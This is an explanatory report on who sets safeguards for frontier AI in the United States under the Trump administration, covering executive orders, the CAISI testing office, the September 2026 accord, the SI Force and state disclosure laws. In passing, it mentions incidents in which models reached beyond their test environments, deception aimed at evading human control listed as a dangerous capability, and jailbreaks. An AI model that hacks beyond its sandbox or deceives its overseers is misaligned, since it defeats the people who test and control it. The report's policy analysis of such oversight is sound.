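# Who should set safeguards for advanced AI in the United States: the Trump administration's positions and the dispute with technology leaders

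## How AI safeguards can be set in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that sets safety rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The companies that build them mostly write their own rules. A small office in the Commerce Department tests some models with the companies' consent, and a growing number of states have passed their own laws. When President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he began by removing the federal rules he inherited, and he has since preferred voluntary arrangements between government and industry. By September 2026, heads of technology companies were calling for regulation, but Trump and Congress showed little urgency, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Other founders, investors and officials argue that a weak regulator, or one that serves the wrong people, could do more harm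 than having no regulator.

A frontier model, such as Anthropic's 2026 model Mythos, is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from causing serious harm. The bluntest safeguard is to limit access to the model. Anthropic, for example, called Mythos too dangerous for public release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026).

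Another kind of safeguard is testing before release. Under agreements that three developers signed in May 2026, government evaluators examine unreleased models. The developers may hand over versions with the built-in protections reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model would do for someone who got around them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). Monitoring begins once people use the model. A company's software might scan conversations for signs that a user is assembling a weapon, and staff might then close the account. In an outside audit, people who do not work for the company check whether it did what it promised. The September accord, a non-binding agreement that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for both internal monitoring and independent audits, according to Free Press Journal's *President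 Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026).

### Who writes, who checks, who enforces

Setting safeguards involves three jobs. The first is writing the rules, such as a ban on releasing a model that can break into banking software unaided. The second is checking whether a particular model complies, and the third is enforcing the rules by making a company stop or pay a penalty. People who agree about who should do one job often disagree about another. For example, an executive may welcome government testing of models but object to the government having the power to block their release.

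A single federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, does much of this work for cars. It crashes vehicles with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. The Associated Press drew the comparison with cars in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Who does these jobs for AI depends on the form that regulation takes.

| Form | Who writes | Who checks | Who enforces |
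|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | The company's staff | The company's managers and board |
| Joint voluntary commitment | Companies together, often with the White House | The companies, or auditors they hire | Nobody directly; critics can shame a company that breaks its word |
| Government testing by agreement | Officials and the developer negotiate the terms | Government testers | Nobody; the developer can decline |
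| Disclosure law | Legislators decide what companies must reveal; companies write the safeguards | Officials and the public, from the companies' reports | An agency or attorney general, through penalties for missing or false reports |
| Licensing | An agency, under a statute | The agency | The agency, by refusing permission |
| Liability after harm | Legislators and courts, in general terms | Courts, once somebody has sued | Injured people, through damages |

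Company policies and joint commitments are both self-regulation. A company policy can have real consequences, since keeping a model from the public means giving up customers, but the managers who adopt it can quickly loosen it. A joint commitment is harder to abandon quietly because rivals and reporters know the terms. It may also acquire some legal force through the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. A company that made a specific public promise and broke it could face a case if the commission chose to bring one. Leading companies had already made a joint commitment under President Joe Biden, voluntarily agreeing to share details of their models with the Commerce Department, according to ABC News. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the September accord as an instruction to companies to police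 themselves. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

Voluntary agreements allow the government to test AI models independently of their developers, but their coverage is limited. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) noted that the government's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The federal review framework, which Trump ordered in June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, is also voluntary. Developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service said this approach could miss something if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria covered too few models, or the review was too short. Outsiders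 cannot easily judge whether the criteria are broad enough or the review is long enough. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics when it declared the framework final on 3 August 2026.

Disclosure laws, which California and New York have passed for frontier developers, take less government expertise to enforce, because an agency needs few engineers to notice that a report is missing. But a company can comply by honestly describing a weak safeguard. Legislators can go further and require testing. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill the Congressional Research Service cites, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. Required testing may amount to licensing, depending on what happens to models that fail.

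Licensing in the strict sense means that nobody may release a model without government permission. Because it puts all three jobs in one agency, the concern about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry or some other narrow group, applies most strongly to it. No general federal licensing rule exists for AI models, and Trump specified in Executive Order 14409 that its section on frontier models does not authorize one.

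Liability can encourage safeguards without a regulator, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. In a typical negligence suit, though, the injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm, which is difficult when a third party misused the model. The threat of damages also adds little further deterrence once the potential harm exceeds the value of everything the company owns.

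### What a president can do without Congress

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. A president can use one to tell agencies how to use powers Congress has already granted, shift staff and priorities, set terms for government purchases, and invite companies to cooperate. An order cannot impose a new duty on a private company unless the Constitution or a statute gives the president that authority. New money has to come from Congress, and any later president can cancel the order by signing another.

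Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to carry it out consistently with existing law and within existing appropriations, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The funding limit matters for the new clearinghouse Trump ordered for software flaws that AI helps to uncover. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested funds for it.

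A president who cannot override state AI laws directly can work through agencies, as Trump did in Executive Order 14365 of December 2025. He told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy statement on AI. He also acknowledged in the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that his administration "must act with the Congress" on a national standard. The order struck down no state law, but news outlets ran headlines saying he had blocked the states, which Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) called a failure of basic civics. The article reads like an opinion piece, but its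 legal point is sound, because preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires a statute or a rule that an agency makes under one.

Presidents have more room to act where Congress has passed broad emergency or security laws. Not all of the Trump administration's dealings with AI developers have been voluntary. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

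Congress could settle most of these matters by statute. It could create duties, fund an agency to enforce them, and decide how much states may regulate. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal from June 2026 that would write existing federal AI programs into law and preempt state AI laws for three years.

Until Congress acts, a state legislature doesn't need federal permission to require companies that do business in the state to disclose their safeguards, to fine them, or to make them liable for harm. Because frontier developers sell nationwide, one large state's rule can change what they do everywhere. Besides preemption, the main limit is the constitutional principle that a state may not unduly burden interstate commerce, an objection Trump raised in the December order. Six months after the order, state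 legislatures were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### Biden's order of 2023 and its revocation

Officials who defend the present policy usually compare it with Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order's best-known provision required developers to report large training runs, the long computations that produce a model. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industrial supply.

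The duty applied to what the order called dual-use foundation models. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published in the Federal Register, defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. The definition still applied to models with built-in protections.

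Because nobody can measure such abilities before a model exists, Biden set a provisional threshold in computing power. Companies had to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Owners also had to report any computing cluster whose machines were in one data center, had fast connections and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that maximum speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days, but real training runs use only part of the theoretical capacity and would take longer. The Commerce Secretary could revise all of these thresholds.

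A reporting company had to describe how it protected its model's weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy the model. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its faults. Until official guidance on such tests existed, the company had to report any tests it had run on biological weapons, software exploits and the model's ability to copy itself. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Biden based this part on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents wide economic powers in a declared emergency.

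Biden's order left companies to write their own safeguards for these models and required them to report the results to the government, but the reporting duty included no power to block a release. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls the policy the Trump administration inherited "overreaching and harmful." That is hard to defend as a description of the reporting duty, but there is more support for it as a worry about where the order was heading. Biden also asked the Department of Homeland Security for recommendations on regulating the training and release of models that might help with weapons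 of mass destruction, and told agencies to take steps toward making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, before its measures had time to become an established system. The Congressional Research Service found tasks similar to some of the revoked ones in the later Executive Order 14409, though with more emphasis on protecting systems from attack than on making AI itself safe.

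### CAISI, the government's testing office

The AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration set up in the Commerce Department, survived the revocation. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that Carvao (2025) read as a move from safety to "secure innovation". By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) attributes this change to a September 2026 order in which Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but the federal government now uses it for ordinary AI as well.

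CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also assesses foreign models, and its duties include serving as industry's main contact in government and guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

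The office announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

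CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, ABC News reported. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed.

CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to suit the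 industry. Others expect closer ties to the president to bring CAISI influence and perhaps money.

### Timeline, January 2025 to December 2026

- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 3 June 2025: Lutnick announces that the AI Safety Institute will become CAISI.
- July 2025: Trump releases an AI Action Plan that calls for removing "onerous regulations", in the White House's words.
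- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary federal review of new models.
- 3 August 2026: The White House declares the federal review framework final but does not publish it.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and six companies sign the September accord.
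- October 2026: Trump names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as AI czar, and ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reports the founding of the SI Force.
- 4 December 2026: Trump defends the term "super intelligence" and adds that the technology might sometimes be "too super", Giella reports.

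## What the administration's orders and accord say

The Trump administration set out its general approach to AI in *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of recommendations to federal agencies published on 23 July 2025. The administration mostly wanted less regulation. It wanted the White House science office to ask businesses which federal rules held AI back, and the budget office to work with agencies on revising or repealing them. It wanted agencies that fund AI to consider how heavily a state regulated the technology. It also called for a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission had opened under Biden, in case any rested on legal theories that would unduly burden AI. The commission is the agency best placed to hold a company to its public promises about safety.

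The administration gave more support to testing. It warned that the most powerful models might soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the making of chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers, and suggested that regulators might in time use the results when applying existing law. Developers did not have to hand over their models. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* described the plan as a vision with few guardrails for OpenAI and its competitors, and argued that Trump had until then regulated the industry only on ideological grounds, as when he restricted federal purchases of "woke" AI. That description is roughly accurate about binding rules, but it omits the testing recommendation. Trump took up federal testing of new models a year later, with a different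 agency in charge.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Much of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, concerns the defense of computer systems. In section 2 he gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian networks. He also told the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get better security tools, which could include the most capable AI models where appropriate. This focus on defense helps to explain the model review in section 3, because a model that finds flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders, and defenders benefit from having it first.

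Trump gave the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) and the Secretary of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the review. The War Department was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The deadline was Saturday, 1 August, and the White House declared the federal review framework final on Monday, 3 August.

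The officials' first task was to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which testers score different models. It measures only what Trump's text, as published in the Federal Register, calls "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. Biden's 2023 order also covered biological weapons and deception. Secrecy makes sense because a published list of tasks could guide attackers and let developers prepare their models for the test. But it also means that a developer cannot work out alone whether its model is over the threshold, as it could under Biden's rule just by counting arithmetic operations.

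A model that passes the threshold becomes a covered frontier model. Read strictly, the order has the NSA's director set the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the War Department. The next subsection lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets the threshold, without naming an official. The natural reading is that the director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The order contains no procedure for a developer to dispute a designation.

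The order does not mention CAISI, which the Action Plan had put in the lead. It required the three departments to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST, CAISI's parent body, when they designed the review, but it does not require the NSA's director to consult the Secretary about the threshold. A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer questions about CAISI's absence, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. CAISI's agreements with developers continue separately, so a company could in principle face two sets of voluntary government tests.

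The second task was to design the voluntary framework. Its best-known provision lets a developer give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". News reports often misstated this as a period before the public release. Newsday (2026) described a review of up to a month, and *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* also counted the 30 days back from the public release.

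For example, a developer might plan to let a group of banks and utilities try a new model on 1 September and to put it on general sale on 1 October. Under the order's wording, the government would examine the model in August, before the banks and utilities tried it. Under the version in the news reports, the government would start in September, at about the same time as they did.

The order also does not guarantee a pause before the public gets a new model, though the mistaken version suggests it does. It sets no interval between release to trusted partners and release to everyone else, so a developer could do both on the same day. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that gave officials access for a weekend would still fit the order's description. The order requires the framework to protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, but it contains no instructions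 for officials who find something alarming. The unpublished framework may be firmer on these points. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a 9 September letter from advocates of AI policy in the public interest, urged Trump to release the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access.

The government and the developer then choose the trusted partners together. The stated purposes are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner, but the order has no criteria for choosing the rest. A power company with old software is an obvious choice. A large bank, a cloud provider or a security firm would also have a defensive reason to want the model early, and would gain an advantage over competitors who had to wait.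 A firm that was passed over could not appeal under the order.

In section 3(c), Trump stated that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. Congress can still pass a licensing law, and agencies keep any powers they hold under other statutes, which Trump expressly preserved in section 5.

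The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but pointed to the "significant institutional architecture" it creates, with secret NSA benchmarks and a government-managed review window. The warning is fair, because once the NSA has a standing process for judging models, a later president or Congress could make it compulsory without having to build it first. The firm's claim that the order was the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release is less convincing, since CAISI had been testing unreleased models for some time.

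Section 4 is the only part of the order backed by criminal penalties, and it concerns people who misuse AI. In it, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer, or to commit another crime while doing so. He named existing laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. The section creates no new offense and does not require developers to prevent the misuse.

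### The draft that Trump abandoned in May

Trump had been due to sign a similar order at a White House ceremony on 21 May 2026 but postponed it. Newsday reported that he worried the policy could weaken America's technological lead. Less than two weeks later he quietly signed the new order, as O'Brien (2026) noted in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

Reports from that month describe a divided White House. Officials had been considering a stronger system that might require a company to get a government "green light" before releasing an advanced model, according to a Politico report relayed by the Miami Herald. Another Politico report, based on anonymous White House sources and summarized by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described three camps. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, wanted an approach that favored innovation. Defense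 Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on frontier models such as Mythos because he feared foreign adversaries would turn them into weapons. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to give the government a voluntary first look. The signed order largely follows the approach Wiles and Bessent wanted, and it puts the Treasury first among the responsible departments. It gives Hegseth's department control of the benchmark through the NSA.

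BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, found only two notable differences between the draft and the final order. The draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14, and Trump settled on 30. He also added the Commerce Secretary, whose department houses the government's AI testing office, to the officials whom the three departments had to consult.

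Sources disagree about whether the draft would have been compulsory. BGR wrote that it "allowed" up to 90 days of access, while *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reported that it "would have required" companies to provide access 90 days ahead. BGR's version is more likely, because a switch from compulsory to voluntary review would have been the biggest change, and BGR did not list it. The other article also found few substantive changes apart from the shorter period, even though it called the draft a requirement. The "green light" idea probably belonged to an earlier stage of the discussions, not to the document that Trump declined to sign.

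Trump apparently changed his mind because senior aides persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely, according to two officials cited in the same article. He approved the revised order on the evening of Monday, 1 June.

### The September accord

The order was about showing new models to the government, while the September accord covers how companies control their own models and gives the government no role in any of its four commitments. Trump posted the accord, which is two pages long including signatures, on his social media platform after a White House meeting on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gave its title as "Joint Commitment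 on Frontier Responsibilities".

Six executives signed alongside Trump: Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Brockman is OpenAI's president; its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign. Musk also runs SpaceX, the company the White House named when it listed the participants in December. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither has made the accord's promises about auditors and boards, though Microsoft had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models.

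The signatories began from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and committed each company that trains and deploys frontier models to what they called four layers of controls and audits.

The first layer consists of internal controls. Each company must monitor its models' capabilities and how well they follow its intentions, during training and use. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, which makes it broader than the NSA's benchmark. Companies must also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is the most concrete promise in the document and the one an outsider could most easily catch a company breaking. It was prompted by recent incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, which Mascellino noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all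 disclosed.

The second layer is an internal team with the power to make sure the controls work and the company fixes any problems. For the third, the company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text the Free Press Journal reproduced. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from the auditors and the teams that run the controls, and makes sure the company addresses their findings.

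Banks and listed companies use a similar structure. Some employees check their colleagues' work, an outside firm checks both groups, and the directors hear from all of them. This makes problems harder to hide, because a manager would have to get them past several groups with different bosses.

The auditors check whether a company's safety controls are "operating as intended", but the company itself decides what is intended. Suppose a company decides to scan one conversation in a thousand for signs that a user is making a weapon. If its software reliably does so, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring operates as intended, even though it would miss nearly all such conversations. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) described the auditors as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which sounds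 broader than the accord's text. The text covers the safety controls and does not require auditors to assess whether those controls are strong enough. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to write updated standards and best practices. If those meetings produce a common minimum standard, auditors will have a better benchmark than each company's own intentions.

"Independent" also needs a definition, especially for board members. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can decide who sits on the board. A director he chose might be willing to contradict him about a dangerous model, but the accord has no rule for choosing the committee or against removing a member who objects.

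Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves, Mascellino reported. A moral obligation by itself gives nobody a claim in court, and the accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump also compared the document to a constitution and called it "a form of protection". The comparison overstates the accord's force, since a constitution normally comes with courts that can overrule the people who signed it. At the same event, he said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he named no members.

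The signatories wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and they promised to carry out the controls and audits whether or not a law required them. The accord doesn't commit them to supporting any particular bill, but it could matter in Congress, because a company that has signed it will find it harder to argue later that mandatory audits are unworkable. A law that only codified the four layers would let each company write its own safeguards and would be far less restrictive than licensing.

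### The change to "super intelligence"

*Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), a White House order from the day of the signing, makes "Super Intelligence", or SI, the government's standard term in official letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but not in statutes, which only Congress can reword. Giella reported that the White House said the new term better captures the technology's promise and rapid progress. Trump later called people who still used the old term "the enemy".

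The order does not change which systems federal law covers. Trump defined super intelligence using the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That definition includes spam filters. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

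The new term makes official documents harder to read, because "Super Intelligence" now refers both to the accord on frontier models and to software in any office. Agencies have followed the order unevenly. Giella found a State Department page that uses "Super Intelligence" at the top and "AI" four times further down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would also keep it, except when discussing models near or beyond superintelligence.

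### The SI Force and its deadlines

In early October, after the meeting with the executives, Trump announced a body to follow up on the accord, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary in the War Department; Scott Kupor, who became the government's head of personnel in 2025; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission the same year.

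The SI Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, that started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. The members decided to ask the president's science advisers to report on the dangers of AI in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses; and "model control and accountability". According to the White House, they discussed no new laws or rules.

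Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run the working group on the accord. Michael is responsible for building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its built-in restrictions). This goes beyond the accord, whose four layers keep all reporting inside the company. The four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", but they set no penalty. Stan does not identify any law that would require a company to report.

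Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization to write safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Member companies fund such an organization, which makes rules for all of them. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the self-regulatory organization for American stockbrokers. How closely an AI organization would resemble that one depends on whether any government agency could reject its rules or punish it for not applying them.

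The Justice Department has a task force whose name is confusingly similar to the SI Force's. Dille (2026) explained in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that this task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main link to the SI Force. Giella seems to treat the two as one body, and attributes guidance from the Justice Department's group to the SI Force, which Clayton leads.

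The accord had no dates. The companies supplied some when they met the SI Force in early December, and the White House published them on the evening of 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, listed five deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee that reviews compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also reported the meeting and the auditor deadline.

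These dates make a vague promise something reporters can check in the new year, but only if the companies answer questions, since only the roadmap has to be public. Oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the auditor to apply. Companies may sensibly want an auditor's advice while they write the standards, but the auditor would then be assessing work it had helped produce. The standards are also internal, so six companies could adopt six different minimums.

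As of 6 December, the commitments were still voluntary, and Stan found nothing to fix when the auditors must finish their work.

### Who enforces the commitments, and what they leave open

The table compares the commitments in the order and the accord on the same questions. "Nothing stated" means the document specifies no consequence, though another law may impose one.

| Commitment | Who writes the terms | Who checks | Who enforces | What follows a breach |
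|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order: designation as a covered frontier model | The NSA's director sets a secret threshold | Government testers, if the developer comes forward | Nobody can make a developer come forward | Nothing stated |
| Order: government access for up to 30 days | Agencies, working with developers | Officials, who know whether they got access | Nobody | Nothing stated; the developer may still release the model |
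| Order: early access for trusted partners | The government and the developer choose together | Nobody named | Nobody | Nothing stated |
| Order: protection of the developer's secrets | Agencies, working with developers | Nobody named | Nobody; the order gives developers no right to sue | Nothing stated; a contract or another law may help |
| Accord: internal controls | The company | Its internal team and its external auditor | Managers, under a board committee | The company must fix the problem; no outside penalty |
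| Accord: internal team | The company | The external auditor and the board committee | The board committee | No outside penalty |
| Accord: external audit | Nobody named; probably the company and its auditor | The board committee, which receives the reports | The board committee | No outside penalty |
| Accord: board committee | The company's board | Nobody outside the company | The board | No outside penalty |
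| Deadlines of December 2026 | The companies and the SI Force | Probably the SI Force | Nobody | Nothing stated; officials can complain in public |

The enforcement column is the emptiest, as one would expect of voluntary arrangements. Neither document gives an independent body both knowledge of a model and the power to stop its release. The order lets the government examine a model but not act on what it finds, and the accord's board committee can act but answers to the company.

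A company that broke its commitments might still face action under other laws, from prosecutors as well as the Federal Trade Commission. On 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programs, which are companies' internal systems for trying to prevent crime, at firms that develop, deploy or use SI. Those firms could include a retailer with a customer-service chatbot under the official definition of SI.

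*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's nine-page memo cites the September accord, and that prosecutors will expect companies to have rigorous controls and to find and fix problems quickly. This gives the accord a little indirect legal weight. If a company's AI were involved in a crime, a prosecutor could ask why the company had not done what its chief executive had agreed to. But the department said it will not act as a "general regulator" of AI, so a signatory that never hired an auditor would have little to fear from it unless a crime was suspected.

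The largest gap in the accord concerns the auditor's terms. In an ordinary audit, the client and the auditor agree in writing on what the auditor may examine, how long the work will take and who will see the results. Neither the four layers nor the December deadlines assign those decisions to anyone else, so each company will presumably negotiate them with a firm that it pays, a conflict of interest that financial auditors have long had to manage. An auditor with full access to a model and its training records could learn a great deal, but the accord would equally accept a report from one who relied only on policy documents and a few interviews. The reports go to the board committee, and the accord does not require the company to send them to the government or publish them, even if the auditor finds that the controls have failed.

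The accord's deadlines are just as loose. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December 2026, receive the first report in 2028, and still meet them all. Several new models might come out in between. The accord does not require companies to wait for an audit before releasing a model, or specify what a company must do with a model already on sale if an audit goes badly.

The accord's key term is also open to interpretation. The signatories promised controls on "frontier models" without setting a level of capability or computing power at which a model counts as one. A company could decide that a smaller model, or a modified version of an old one, does not qualify. It is unclear how the promises apply to a model that a company uses only internally. The internal controls cover "training and deployment", and a company might argue that it has not deployed a model it never sold.

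The order has a similar problem with updates. Developers often revise their models, and a revision can add abilities. Section 3 does not settle whether the NSA needs to reassess a model it has already assessed when a new version comes out, or whether the developer may give trusted partners the new version immediately. The agencies may have dealt with this in the unpublished framework. Any answers about the accord would have to come from the companies or the SI Force, whose 120 days end on 12 February 2027.

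## State AI laws and the attempt to override them

Three states have passed binding rules for frontier models. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, New York's will take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026. All three are mainly disclosure laws, and none requires a license to release a model.

California adopted a disclosure law after a stricter bill failed. Its legislature passed the stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the controversy helped turn later bills in California, New York and Michigan toward transparency and away from liability. Newsom signed the milder SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

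### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden used in 2023. Most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally applied to models with computing costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that added the revenue test and brought the act close to California's law.

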